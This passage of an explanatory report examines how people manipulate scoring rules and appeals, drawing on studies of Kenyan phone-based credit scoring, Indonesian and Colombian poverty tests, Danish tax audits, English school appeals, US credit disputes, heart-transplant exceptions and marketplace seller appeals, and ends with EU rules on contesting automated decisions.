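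The order of these costs makes sense, but the individual estimates are imprecise. In a direct comparison, participants sent an estimated 24.5 more texts for each extra cent per text, with a standard error of 16.1, so the increase could be chance. When all the behaviours are taken together, the evidence that participants responded to the payments is much stronger (p < 0.001). They also responded less to deductions than to rewards, which the simple cost formula doesn't allow for.

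Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. Participants who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring them. The researchers left most of these side effects out of the model because they were too uncertain to estimate.

Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than the others. Observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as one at the 10th.

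A lender may not be able to run such an experiment, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The predictions were only loosely correlated (0.30) with how hard each behavior was to change in the experiment. They implied that an extra call was 1.4 times as hard to add as an extra text, while in the experiment it was about 14 times as hard. In simulations, a rule based on these predictions still predicted income better than a standard rule, and predicted intelligence about equally well.

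### What disclosure cost the decision maker

In the last part of the experiment, the app classified participants on targets that were either personal characteristics, such as income or intelligence, or measures of phone use, such as how many texts someone had sent in her first week. The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw only the target and the reward or also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what different amounts of phone use would earn them.

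They also compared a standard rule with a robust one. The standard rule came from LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most predictive features. For the robust rule, they used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond to any set of weights, then chose the weights that would work best after people had responded. This rule is the Stackelberg solution from the earlier theory, estimated from data.

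For income, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.63 cents per call made. The robust rule deducted only 0.11 per text and added 0.54 per call. It also ignored incoming texts, and deducted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, because evening texts are harder to change than texts in general.

As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the damage comes from people responding by different amounts. When Björkegren and colleagues left the unexplained differences in gaming ability out of their model, it predicted the rules' errors no better than if they had assumed nobody would manipulate.

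Among participants who saw the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% among those who had to guess it.

The next table shows the typical gap between what the app paid participants and what their true characteristics merited, measured as root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large gaps.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
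|---|---|---|
| All targets, standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| All targets, robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |
| Income only, standard rule | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Income only, robust rule | $3.53 | $3.48 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If the decision maker switched to the robust rule when it disclosed the formula, the error was only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gave this increase as about 8%. For a decision maker that already used the robust rule, the table implies that disclosure would raise the error by 11%.

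The losses depend heavily on the target. For income alone, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by less than 4%, and the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Across all targets, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure is statistically significant (p = 0.021). Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) favoured targets for which the two rules differed clearly, as they explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They acknowledge that this tends to pick targets sensitive to manipulation, so the average loss for a random selection of targets might well be smaller than 23%.

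The rules were also poor predictors before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income between participants, which the researchers attribute to a small, fairly uniform sample observed for a short time. A commercial lender with a more informative rule could lose more accuracy to manipulation.

Using the estimated costs, the researchers predicted that the error of the disclosed standard rule would reach $7.78, but it reached only $4.64. People in Nairobi did not exploit the rule as fully as a perfectly rational applicant would, much like the online participants who misjudged which parts of a college application mattered. For the robust rule, the predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13.

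These results partly support Cofone and Strandburg's view that decision makers can disclose more than they usually do. Disclosure reduced accuracy, but choosing better weights recovered more than half of the loss. The experiment did not test their suggestion that a decision maker should list the features and withhold only the weights, because participants saw either the whole formula or no features.

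Secrecy may also have worked better in the experiment than it would for a lender. The researchers never gave participants a secret challenge for a target whose formula they had already seen. A lender can't stop its customers from sharing what they learn or from studying its decisions for months, as the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards did.

The researchers simulated two common alternatives to a robust rule. A lender can drop the features that people can change most easily, but this also throws away useful information. Or it can retrain the model on manipulated data. Retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, but further rounds made it worse. At predicting intelligence, the retrained rule eventually did worse than the original.

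It is unclear how far the estimated costs apply to borrowers. Average weekly payments were close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time (about $4.80). But participants could keep the money, while borrowers have to repay it. The researchers had also invited participants to change their behaviour, so they had no reason to feel dishonest or fear a penalty.

### Hiding a television or doing without one

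Governments often judge need from possessions, because many poor households have no payslips or tax records. A proxy-means test combines facts such as housing and household goods into an estimate of how poor a family is. If families learn that a television counts against them, they can hide it (misreporting), or they can sell it or put off buying one (gaming). Both make the family look poorer to the programme, but gaming also leaves it without a television.

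*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) separated the two responses in an experiment with the Indonesian government. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and phone SIM cards to the census of 25 million households that it uses to target aid. The researchers compared these provinces with the others, using a separate survey six months later and data on television sales and SIM cards. *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that promotes such trials, gives a sample of 297,276 households in 34 provinces.

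Six months after the census, households in provinces with the extra questions reported owning fewer televisions. Björkegren and colleagues (2020), citing a 2018 version of the study, put the underreporting at 16%. Television sales did not change, and the effect on reported ownership later faded. The most natural explanation is that some families hid their televisions, but few gave one up to look poorer.

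The survey was separate from the census that determined who got aid, so the 16% does not directly measure lying in applications. The researchers needed it because the census in the other provinces did not include the question. Families who had heard the question had a reason to repeat the lie if they thought any official-looking survey might affect their benefits. They may have stopped lying once they no longer connected the subject with aid.

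The trial could also have missed a small change in sales, because the government assigned the questions by province and Indonesia had only 34 provinces at the time. Banerjee and colleagues conclude only that distortions to what people buy are "likely small". Their result also covers just one new question about one kind of purchase. A rule that denied aid to anyone with a motorbike might have a larger effect, especially if inspectors looked for motorbikes.

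Neither reported nor actual ownership of SIM cards changed. A family can hide a SIM card at least as easily as a television, so ease of concealment does not fully explain which possessions people misreport. Families may not have thought SIM cards made them look wealthy, but the results alone can't show this.

If a government dropped televisions from its formula because people lie about them, it would lose a useful sign of wealth from everyone who answers truthfully. It could check some of the answers instead. But on appeal, a refused family that owns no television faces the same suspicion as one that has moved its set to a neighbour's house, and an inspector's visit may not reveal the difference.

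### Bunching below a threshold

Banerjee and colleagues detected manipulation by comparing randomly chosen provinces. When a government applies the same rule to everyone, researchers can sometimes detect manipulation by checking the scores for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold.

Suppose a programme accepts households with a poverty score below 47. Before anyone knew the formula, a district had about 1,000 households in each one-point band around that score. After the formula leaks, the records look like this:

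| Score | Expected households | Recorded households |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 46 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| 46 to 47 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| 47 to 48 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 48 to 49 | 1,000 | 900 |

The two bands below the threshold contain 600 more households than expected, and the two above it contain 600 fewer. The simplest explanation is that someone moved 600 households from above the threshold to below it. Poverty itself would not make the number of families drop so sharply between 46.5 and 47.5.

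The estimate depends on the expected numbers, which a researcher can take from the earlier distribution if she has data from before the leak. Otherwise, she has to fit a smooth curve to scores further from the threshold and assume that the true distribution follows it. That assumption fails if, for instance, the formula gives points in large steps, because scores then cluster even when everyone is honest.

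In a well-known case, Colombia scored households from interviews about their living conditions and used the scores to decide who qualified for social programmes. In 2011 Camacho and Conover showed that a sharp break had appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold, with many more households than expected scoring just low enough to qualify. The break appeared at about the time when local officials received the scoring formula. This timing makes an innocent explanation less likely, because a break caused by the questionnaire itself would have appeared earlier.

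Local politicians had a motive to help. Camacho and Conover found that the break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. Some politicians had already been timing household interviews around local elections before the formula became known. This suggests that officials played an important part in the manipulation. Families took part too. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of people hiding or moving their possessions, and of "borrowing and lending children", presumably to make their households look needier.

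Björkegren and colleagues (2020) cite Camacho and Conover's estimate that manipulation corresponded to 7% of Colombia's National Health and Social Security budget. A poverty score is only a proxy for need, so some of the families whom officials moved below the threshold may have needed the help. But politicians chose whom to help, and equally needy families without connections in local government kept their true scores.

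That family would have a hard time appealing. If its score is 48 and the threshold is 47, the authority has applied the rule correctly, and an appeal claiming that the family's data are incorrect will fail. Its complaint is that a neighbour with a true score of 49 has a recorded score of 46. In the invented district, 600 of the 2,600 households just below the threshold are there because of manipulation, but nobody can tell from the numbers which 600. Bunching therefore cannot justify taking a benefit away from a particular family, although it can show that a programme has a problem.

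Bunching also reveals only some kinds of manipulation. A family that understates its possessions without knowing the formula may lower its score from 60 to 52, or from 45 to 37, and neither change creates bunching at the threshold. If officials know auditors look for bunching, they can give favoured families a score of 41 instead of 46. The absence of bunching is therefore weak evidence that applicants are honest.

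In the basic game-theoretic model, applicants manipulate just enough to reach the threshold. Ordinary participants in the Kenyan trial were less precise, even with the formula and a calculator. Colombian officials had the formula and filled in or oversaw many forms, so they could aim at the threshold more easily than a single household usually can. The model assumes a fully informed manipulator, so it may describe intermediaries like these officials better than it describes most applicants.

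### Income that someone else reports

Officials in Colombia could alter the facts they were supposed to record. A decision maker is better protected if someone with no stake in the outcome supplies the facts. Tax authorities do this by having employers report wages and banks report interest directly to them. An employee who understates her wages then contradicts a figure the authority already has.

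In a 2011 study with the Danish tax authority, Kleven and colleagues took a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly selected half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both groups.

Audited taxpayers had hidden almost none of the income that third parties reported, but a substantial share of their self-reported income, such as earnings from self-employment. Third parties report most income in Denmark, so evasion was modest overall.

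The second year tested deterrence. An earlier audit and a threatening letter each led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected income reported by third parties. The formula for deterring false appeals explains the difference through p, the probability that the authority catches a lie. For wages, p is already close to 1 because a computer can compare the return with the employer's report, so a threat of further checks adds nothing. A credible letter does raise p for self-reported income, where it is low without an audit.

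The difference in evasion between the two kinds of income suggests that unusual honesty isn't the only reason Danes evade little tax, since a general dislike of lying would limit evasion on both. People with self-reported income may differ from employees in other ways, but those differences can't explain the effect of the letters, which the authority assigned at random.

Kleven and colleagues also used large jumps in tax rates to test whether higher rates increase evasion. They found that higher rates did increase evasion on self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with legal tax avoidance and other changes in behaviour. The opportunity to hide income seems to have mattered much more than the reward for hiding a little more of it.

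Audits don't catch all evasion, and third-party reports can be wrong. If an employer pays part of a wage in cash and leaves it out of its report, a worker's tax return that also omits the cash will match the report, and an audit may miss it. The finding of almost no evasion is therefore strongest where the employer gains nothing from a false report, or where too many people in the firm would have to keep quiet about it.

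This makes the origin of a document important in an appeal. If Marta asks her employer for a letter to the bank, the employer knows what she needs it to show and may want to do her a favour. The employer filed its monthly report to the tax authority before the bank refused her. The report also covers every employee, so falsifying her entry could get the firm into trouble with the authority. With her permission, the bank could check her claim of 2,900 euros against that report.

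Honest cash workers often have no third-party record of their income, but the Danish results suggest that false claims will be concentrated among people whose income nobody else reports. A bank could reasonably check appeals from this group more often. It could also warn applicants before they appeal, since the threatening letters show that people respond to the prospect of a check.

### What people change, and who changes it for them

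In each country, people mostly manipulated what they could change easily or with little risk of detection. The studies support different parts of this pattern. In Kenya, every change was visible to the app, so the trial isolates the effect of how hard a change was to make. In Denmark, people could underreport wages as easily as other income, so the difference in evasion reflects the risk of detection. In Indonesia, families changed their answers about televisions but kept the televisions. The evidence from Colombia is weaker on this point because no one compared easily hidden facts with others in the published scores.

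The main advantage of the three trials is random assignment, which allowed the researchers to attribute differences to the disclosure of a formula, a new question or a threatening letter. Other causes are harder to rule out in the Colombian data, but those data cover a whole programme over several years, with real benefits and elections at stake. A short trial might have missed the local politicians' involvement, since they needed time to learn the formula and a chance to gain votes.

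Intermediaries also appear in other records. In a 2019 study of New York high school exams, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, Dee and colleagues found that teachers raised the marks of students who had narrowly failed. A teacher may do this out of sympathy, and a hospital that requests an exception for a patient may have mixed motives too. In either case the applicant may not have lied, and penalizing her would not penalize the person who changed the record.

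Niehaus and colleagues (2013), cited by Björkegren and colleagues (2020), found that when corrupt officials run a programme, using more indicators of poverty can make it less accurate at reaching the poor, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. If the only criterion is, for example, land ownership, a villager can see that an official has broken the rule. A formula with twenty criteria gives the official more answers to alter, and few people outside the office could tell that he had.

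More enforcement can also help people learn to evade it. The same paper describes a study by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak of fish vendors in Chile, in which stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could help vendors learn how inspectors worked and undermine the ban more effectively. Applicants may likewise learn to evade checks on appeals if an authority checks often but always in the same way.

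## Records of appeals, disputes and requests for exceptions

In the 2024/25 school year, panels in England upheld 19% of the admission appeals they heard. American review boards approve about 97% of requests to move a heart patient up the transplant waiting list. This difference doesn't show that heart doctors are more honest than parents, because approval rates depend not only on how many claims are true but also on how often reviewers accept true claims and how often they accept false ones.

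The three invented agencies below all uphold 22% of appeals.

| | Claims that are true | True claims upheld | False claims upheld | All claims upheld | Successful claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% | 82% |
| Agency B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 22% | 64% |
| Agency C | 10% | 40% | 20% | 22% | 18% |

Most people who appeal to Agency A tell the truth, and the reviewer rejects most of their appeals. At Agency C, nine in ten claims are false, and so are most of the claims that succeed. The 22% figure alone does not distinguish the two agencies.

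Real appeals are even harder to sort into honest and dishonest ones. A parent can truthfully describe a difficult journey to school and lose because the panel thinks it isn't difficult enough. A borrower can dispute a debt she has forgotten, so her claim is untrue but she isn't lying. To learn about honesty from such records, a researcher needs evidence of the truth that is independent of the reviewer's decision.

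### School appeals in England

The Department for Education's *Admission appeals in England*, published in August 2025, gives these figures for places starting in the 2024/25 school year:

| | Lodged | Heard | Upheld | Share of heard appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant classes | 8,250 | 5,128 | 499 | 9.7% |
| Other primary classes | 6,334 | 3,871 | 1,096 | 28.3% |
| Secondary schools | 37,289 | 29,640 | 5,903 | 19.9% |
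| All | 51,873 | 38,639 | 7,498 | 19.4% |

About a quarter of the appeals never reached a hearing. A family may withdraw because the school has since offered the child a place from its waiting list, so a withdrawn appeal isn't a sign that the claim was false.

Panels upheld appeals for older primary classes almost three times as often as appeals for infant classes, which take children up to about seven. The law limits infant classes to 30 pupils, with some exceptions, so a panel has much less freedom to add another child. This limit explains the difference in success rates better than any difference in parents' honesty. Parents also appeal less often over infant places (1.3% of admissions, compared with 4.6% for older primary classes). If parents with weak cases are the ones who don't appeal, the limit reduces a typical appeal's chances by even more than the difference in success rates.

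Success rates vary widely between local authorities. Cerrone and colleagues report that, among authorities that heard at least one appeal, rates ranged from zero to 67% for primary schools and zero to 95% for secondary schools. In Sunderland, 39 of 41 secondary appeals succeeded, while in Reading none of 63 did. If each secondary appeal in England independently had a 19.9% chance of success, the probability of all 63 failing would be less than one in a million.

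Panels in Westminster upheld 8 of 12 primary appeals, the highest rate in the country, but none of 58 secondary appeals. A difference in honesty between primary and secondary parents in the same London borough is unlikely to explain this gap.

Cerrone and colleagues take the spread as a sign that panels interpret the national appeals code differently. Local circumstances could also contribute, since one authority's schools may have room for extra pupils, or a school may have misapplied its criteria to a whole group of children, who then all win their appeals. The official statistics record outcomes but not the grounds of each appeal, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

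Some of the variation may reflect how well parents argue. Cerrone and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hunt, who found that disadvantaged and minority pupils are less likely to get into their top-choice school through an appeal. Their parents may have weaker cases, or equally good cases but less help presenting them.

The Department for Education's *Admission appeals in England* (2026) gives the results for the following year, when panels heard 34,711 appeals and upheld 18.5%. In secondary schools the success rate has fallen from 26.3% to 19.5% over ten years. Weaker claims, fuller schools or stricter panels could explain the fall. Results for individual authorities also change quickly. In the new figures, Reading and Westminster each upheld at least one secondary appeal. Haringey, which heard 65 secondary appeals, was the only authority to hear any and uphold none.

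### Credit-report disputes in the United States

Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on about 200 million Americans. Around 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and public offices supply the entries. A consumer who finds a mistake can dispute it as follows:

1. She tells the bureau which entry is wrong and why.
2. The bureau passes the dispute to the lender that supplied the entry, through an electronic system that the bureaus share.
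3. The lender investigates and reports back to the bureau.
4. The bureau keeps, changes or deletes the entry, and tells her the result.

If Marta appeals without a document, her bank can hold that against her. In a credit dispute, missing evidence counts against the lender instead, because the credit bureau must delete or change an entry that nobody can verify. She can also complain directly to the lender.

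The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, hired researchers to find out how often credit reports are wrong, and reported the main results to Congress in December 2012. Its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) summarises those results and describes what happened to the participants a year later. The researchers recruited 1,001 consumers, and a study associate went through each participant's three credit reports with them by telephone. If the participant found an error that could affect their credit score, the associate wrote a dispute letter for them to sign and post. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new copies of the disputed reports.

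| Result | Participants | Share of all 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could affect a score | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one entry changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a change in credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

Each row shows a different error rate. CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, emphasizes the 5% figure. It also praises a 2011 study by the research group PERC as an independent review, although the FTC points out that CDIA paid for it. PERC counted errors per report instead of per consumer, which gives a lower rate because each consumer has three reports.

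The FTC counts an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the entry after the dispute. But the bureau also has to change an entry that the lender can't verify, so some of the 206 people may have won without anyone establishing that they were right. Some of the 56 people who got no change may have been right, because a lender that checks a dispute against its own faulty record will confirm the mistake.

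### Mistaken disputes and mass disputes

A year later, the researchers tried to reach the 179 participants who still had a disputed entry that the bureau had left unchanged. They interviewed 121, of whom 37, or 31%, now accepted that the original entry was correct. The share among all 179 could be anywhere from 21% to 53%, depending on how the 58 people they missed would have answered.

Disputes about unfamiliar accounts show how such mistakes happen. In the first round, 78 people said that an account on their report, such as a credit card, wasn't theirs. The researchers reached 51 of them a year later, and 14 of those recognised the account or thought it might be theirs. A few had permission to use someone else's card, or had co-signed for it.

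These people readily told an interviewer that they had been wrong, which a deliberate liar would be less likely to do. They also had less reason to lie than a refused applicant. The study did not require them to be applying for a loan, so most probably were not, and the researchers paid them $25 or $75 whether or not they found an error. The follow-up is therefore better evidence about honest mistakes than about dishonesty. It suggests that penalizing every failed dispute would punish many people who had simply forgotten an account.

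People who drop a dispute may still believe the entry is wrong. Of the 84 people who still thought an entry was wrong, 42 planned to drop the matter, and they most often said that it wasn't important or that they had no time. Many may not have known the result of their dispute, since 49 of the 121 people interviewed said the bureau had never told them.

The rule that protects consumers from unverifiable entries also gives people with genuine bad debts a reason to dispute them. Suppose a lender fails to answer one dispute in twenty. A borrower who disputes a true entry once has a 5% chance of getting it deleted. If she can try ten times, with the same chance each time, her overall chance is about 40%. The deletion is also likely to last. The law allows a bureau to restore an entry if the lender certifies that it is accurate, but the researchers found this had happened to only 2 of 202 people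 a year after a successful dispute.

Credit-repair firms dispute credit-report entries for paying customers and can send dispute letters in bulk. The danger for a bureau is that repeated disputes of true entries will wear lenders down and delay honest consumers. American law lets bureaus refuse to investigate frivolous disputes, but a firm may also be doing the paperwork for someone who is right and would otherwise give up. Consumer advocates blame the bureaus for making this help necessary. The FTC cites a 2009 report in which the National Consumer Law Center argued that an automated dispute system frustrates people who try to correct errors.

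A letter that someone else wrote, or that looks like hundreds of others, is weak evidence of dishonesty. In the accuracy study, the associates wrote participants' letters in a form similar to a sample that the FTC offers to everyone, and 79% of the people who sent them got at least one change. The study can't show what share of credit-repair disputes are false, because its associates helped each participant look for real errors in their own file.

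### Exceptions for heart patients

Since October 2018, the American allocation system has sorted adults waiting for a heart into six statuses, with status 1 the most urgent. Most patients reach the top statuses through test results or treatments that show how badly their heart is failing. If a patient does not meet the criteria for a higher status, her transplant centre can request an exception by arguing to a regional review board that her case is as urgent as those of patients who do.

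The 2018 reform increased the number of statuses, partly to reduce the need for exceptions. Instead, the use of exceptions rose sharply, to between 30% and 40% of listings, according to Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*. They examined 32,714 requests for 11,508 patients up to May 2025. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests. Across centres, the share of patients with a request ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 26%, which suggests that centres differ in how they use exceptions as well as in how ill their patients are.

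A patient moves up the list as soon as her centre submits the request, and the board reviews it afterwards. The request typically takes three days to reach the board. Ahn and colleagues found that 3,007 patients received a heart before their requests reached the board. The boards later denied the requests of 174 of them.

Without their exceptions, many of those 174 patients would have been much lower on the list. The researchers estimate that 67 of the 86 who got a heart at status 2 belonged at status 4 or 6. For 163 of the hearts, they could trace who else was in line, and they counted 11,374 other candidates whom the exceptions had pushed back. Each heart could have gone to only one of these candidates, so the count measures how many places the patients jumped, not how many deaths resulted.

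The earlier condition for deterring false appeals assumed that a bank can withhold the loan when it catches an applicant lying, but a board can't take back a transplanted heart. Instead, the centre faces a report to the national committee that oversees heart allocation, and possibly to a second committee that can put its transplant programme on probation. Ahn and colleagues found no public data on whether any centre faced consequences in these 174 cases. They recommend reviewing requests before patients move up in priority. Waiting for a decision might endanger some patients, but only about 1% died or became too ill for a transplant while their requests were on the way to the board.

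### Telling gaming from medical need

The board's decision to approve or deny a request doesn't prove whether the doctor exaggerated. *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* (Fatma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared patients on a measure that doesn't depend on the board. The US-CRS rates a patient's risk of dying while waiting, on a scale that goes up to 50, based on blood tests and the use of certain heart devices. The researchers applied it to 1,293 patients who had reached the top two statuses through an exception and 850 who had met the criteria.

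| | Median score | Share scoring below 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Status 1, met the criteria | 50 | 2% |
| Status 1, exception | 45 | 33% |
| Status 2, met the criteria | 46 | 19% |
| Status 2, exception | 42 | 41% |

Fatma and colleagues concluded that boards granted many of these exceptions to patients whose cases were not especially urgent. They also found that the score predicted deaths about as well for patients with exceptions as for the others, though the margins of error were wide in the top statuses.

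The gap in status 1 arises partly because ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, counts towards both the score and status 1. Of the patients who met the status 1 criteria, 72% were on ECMO, compared with 5% of those with exceptions. Status 2 allows a fairer comparison, because most patients who met its criteria had devices that don't count towards the score. Patients with exceptions still had lower scores in status 2.

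The pattern reverses lower down the list. In status 3, the median score was 38 for patients with exceptions and 26 for those who met the criteria. Many of these exceptions seem to have served their purpose of helping very ill patients whom the criteria had missed.

Even a low score in status 1 or 2 doesn't prove gaming. People with blood type O wait longer for a heart. Very large patients, who need a large heart, may also wait longer, as may patients whose immune systems would reject many donors' hearts. The score may also understate the danger for patients with certain conditions, including some congenital heart defects. Exceptions are meant for urgent cases, but a doctor may request one for a type O patient because of the longer wait. Her request then overstates the patient's urgency, but for a reason many people would accept. Fatma and colleagues suggest giving such patients separate priority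 points, so that a doctor could state the real reason.

Other researchers have compared deaths among waiting patients with and without exceptions. Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, noted that earlier results conflicted. According to Fatma and colleagues' summary of their findings, patients with exceptions had a lower risk of death than those who met the criteria, by 28% in status 1 and 24% in status 2. Another 2023 study put the differences at 51% and 61%. Such averages could arise if many centres exaggerate a little, if a few exaggerate a lot, or if centres mostly describe their patients accurately and the boards set a low standard.

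The written requests might help distinguish these explanations, but Fatma and colleagues did not read them, and Ahn and colleagues point out that free text is hard to analyse. Children's requests go to a national board, which has written guidance on which exceptions are reasonable. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* reports that 388 of 1,108 children were on the list by exception, and that the board approved nearly all requests that followed the guidance. This shows that the board applies its guidance consistently, but a request can follow the guidance and still exaggerate how ill the child is.

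### What changed for livers

Liver patients also receive a score, and centres can request extra points when the score understates a patient's risk. In May 2019 a national board took over reviews of the requests that don't fit a standard category. The board follows detailed public guidance and decides before the patient gets the points. Ahn and colleagues cite a report on the first two years that found faster decisions, clearly lower approval rates and no effect on deaths among waiting patients.

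If the board had mainly turned away patients in serious danger, deaths would probably have risen. The result therefore suggests that some of the earlier exceptions were unnecessary. It doesn't show whether the doctors who requested them were gaming the system or being cautious on their patients' behalf.

Researchers can also compare how common exceptions are across regions. *Fair is fair*, an article written before the national board existed, cites a study of almost 79,000 patients in which the regions where livers were least scarce had the largest share of patients with exception points. If doctors were inflating scores to beat the competition, exceptions should have been most common where livers were hardest to get. The finding counts against scarcity as the main explanation, but regional boards may also have differed in how readily they approved requests.

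### Seller appeals on an online marketplace

Online marketplaces suspend sellers or remove listings when they suspect a breach of the rules, and sellers can appeal. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a two-stage appeal process on a large marketplace. A first reviewer, the Maker, examines the appeal. If the Maker rejects it, a second reviewer, the Checker, reviews it and can overturn the rejection. Two of the three researchers work for Amazon.

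In a test set of 27 appeals, Checkers overturned 19 rejections, or 70%. In a later set of 136 appeals from four weeks of ordinary operation at the same marketplace, they overturned 48, or 35%. Makers had already rejected every appeal in both sets, so neither figure is the success rate for seller appeals in general.

Du and colleagues argue that Checkers often reach a different answer because they find out more, not because they reason better. A Checker may look up a supplier in a register, ask whether an invoice is genuine or compare it with sales records. In the test set, successful appeals involved an average of 4.9 checks and the others 2.0. This doesn't show that more checking would make more appeals succeed, because a Checker can reject an appeal after one decisive failed check but may need several confirmations before reinstating a seller.

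In one case, a customer had received food three months past its expiry date. The seller sent purchase orders and stock rotation records, and later the results of an independent warehouse inspection. A reviewer also contacted the supplier. The marketplace cleared the seller after 107 days, because the expired item was a single fault among more than 4,500 sales and the marketplace itself had stored and shipped the goods. The complaint was true and the appeal still succeeded, so someone who saw only a record of the outcome could not tell who had been honest.

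The researchers built a system that uses a language model to predict the Checker's decision. It finds similar past cases, works out which checks settled them, and searches the new file for evidence that would satisfy each check. If something essential is missing, the system asks for it instead of guessing. The researchers reported that it agreed with the Checkers on 95.8% of the test appeals, compared with 70.8% for a language model on its own and 87.5% for one that could ask for missing evidence. These percentages correspond to 23, 17 and 21 correct answers out of 24, although the test set had 27 appeals. Using past cases therefore added about two correct answers.

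The system agreed with the Checkers on 132 of the 136 later appeals. It recommended reinstating 47 sellers, all of whom the Checkers had reinstated. That is reassuring, but a system that was wrong about one in twenty of the reinstatements it recommended would still get 47 in a row right about 9% of the time. The comparison also treats the Checkers' decisions as correct, so if a Checker and the system both accepted a forged invoice, the study would count that as a success.

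### Generative AI in appeals and supporting documents

Image generators and language models make it easier to fake a plausible invoice, payslip or employer's letter. Asking for a document helps only while few people with false claims can produce one, as the earlier calculation of credibility showed. None of these records shows how often applicants now submit fabricated evidence. The FTC's researchers collected their data before such tools were widely available, and the school and transplant statistics don't record how people prepared their appeals.

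The marketplace system converts pictures of invoices and other papers into text, and counts a check as complete if something in the file fully supports it, so a forged invoice with the right names and dates might pass. When the system disagreed with the Checkers, it was often because the Checkers had used internal tools the system couldn't access or had arranged for someone to inspect the stock in a warehouse. A seller can't satisfy those checks by adding another document to the file.

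Requests for missing evidence have the same drawback as the explanations discussed earlier. Du and colleagues give the example of a request for the original purchase invoice from the supplier. This tells honest sellers which document to look for, but also shows dishonest sellers what to forge. The marketplace could reduce this risk by finding the supplier's contact details itself and asking the supplier to confirm the invoice.

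The same tools can help people with valid claims. In the credit study, when people abandoned a dispute but still believed they were right, they gave lack of time or too much effort as the reason in about a third of cases. A program that drafts the letter would save some of that time and effort, as the study associates did for the first round of disputes. It would be most useful to people who write with difficulty or don't know which facts matter. But it could also add a wrong date or an invented detail that the applicant doesn't notice before signing, and a reviewer who found the error might conclude that an honest applicant had lied.

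A reviewer who distrusted every polished letter would therefore turn away some of the people the tools help most. She would do better to give the writing little weight either way and check the facts it states. A transplant board would rely less on how persuasively a centre describes a patient and more on the patient's test results. Fatma and colleagues propose showing boards the US-CRS score alongside each request, without letting it settle the decision. The board could then question requests where the score and the requested status differ widely, however well the doctor had written them.

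## Legal rules for appeals that may be dishonest

When a bank can't find out whether an appeal is true, the burden of proof determines who wins. Suppose 200 applicants say the bank has their income wrong, and half of them are right. The bank's checks settle four in five claims correctly and leave 20 true and 20 false claims open. If applicants have to prove their claims, the bank rejects all 40 and wrongs 20 honest people. If the bank has to disprove the claims, it approves all 40, including the 20 false ones.

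The burden of proof also affects how many people lie. If open claims succeed, a false appeal has a one in five chance of succeeding, so anyone can gain by filing one where appeals are free and liars face no penalty. If open claims fail, a liar can win only when a check goes wrong. Most laws that let people challenge automated decisions don't specify which rule applies.

### The right to contest in the European Union

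The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the applicant has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

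Lenders often rely on a score from a credit agency. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The applicant can therefore contest the score with the agency, which knows how the score was calculated.

Article 22 contains no rule about evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues quote the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call the right to contest "barely articulated". Freiesleben and colleagues themselves read the article broadly. They think the right to express a point of view lets applicants submit facts that the model ignored, and that the right to an explanation could cover what-if queries and disagreement between equally good models. They accept that this reading would burden companies.

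Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. In *Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025), a refugee wanted the Hungarian asylum authority to correct the gender in its register. The CJEU held that an authority can ask for evidence reasonably needed to show that an entry is wrong, but can't demand proof of surgery. By the same reasoning, Marta's bank could probably ask her for a payslip. While the bank checks her claim, Article 18 lets her demand that it stop using the disputed figure. A false claim can therefore keep a true but damaging entry out of use until the check is finished.

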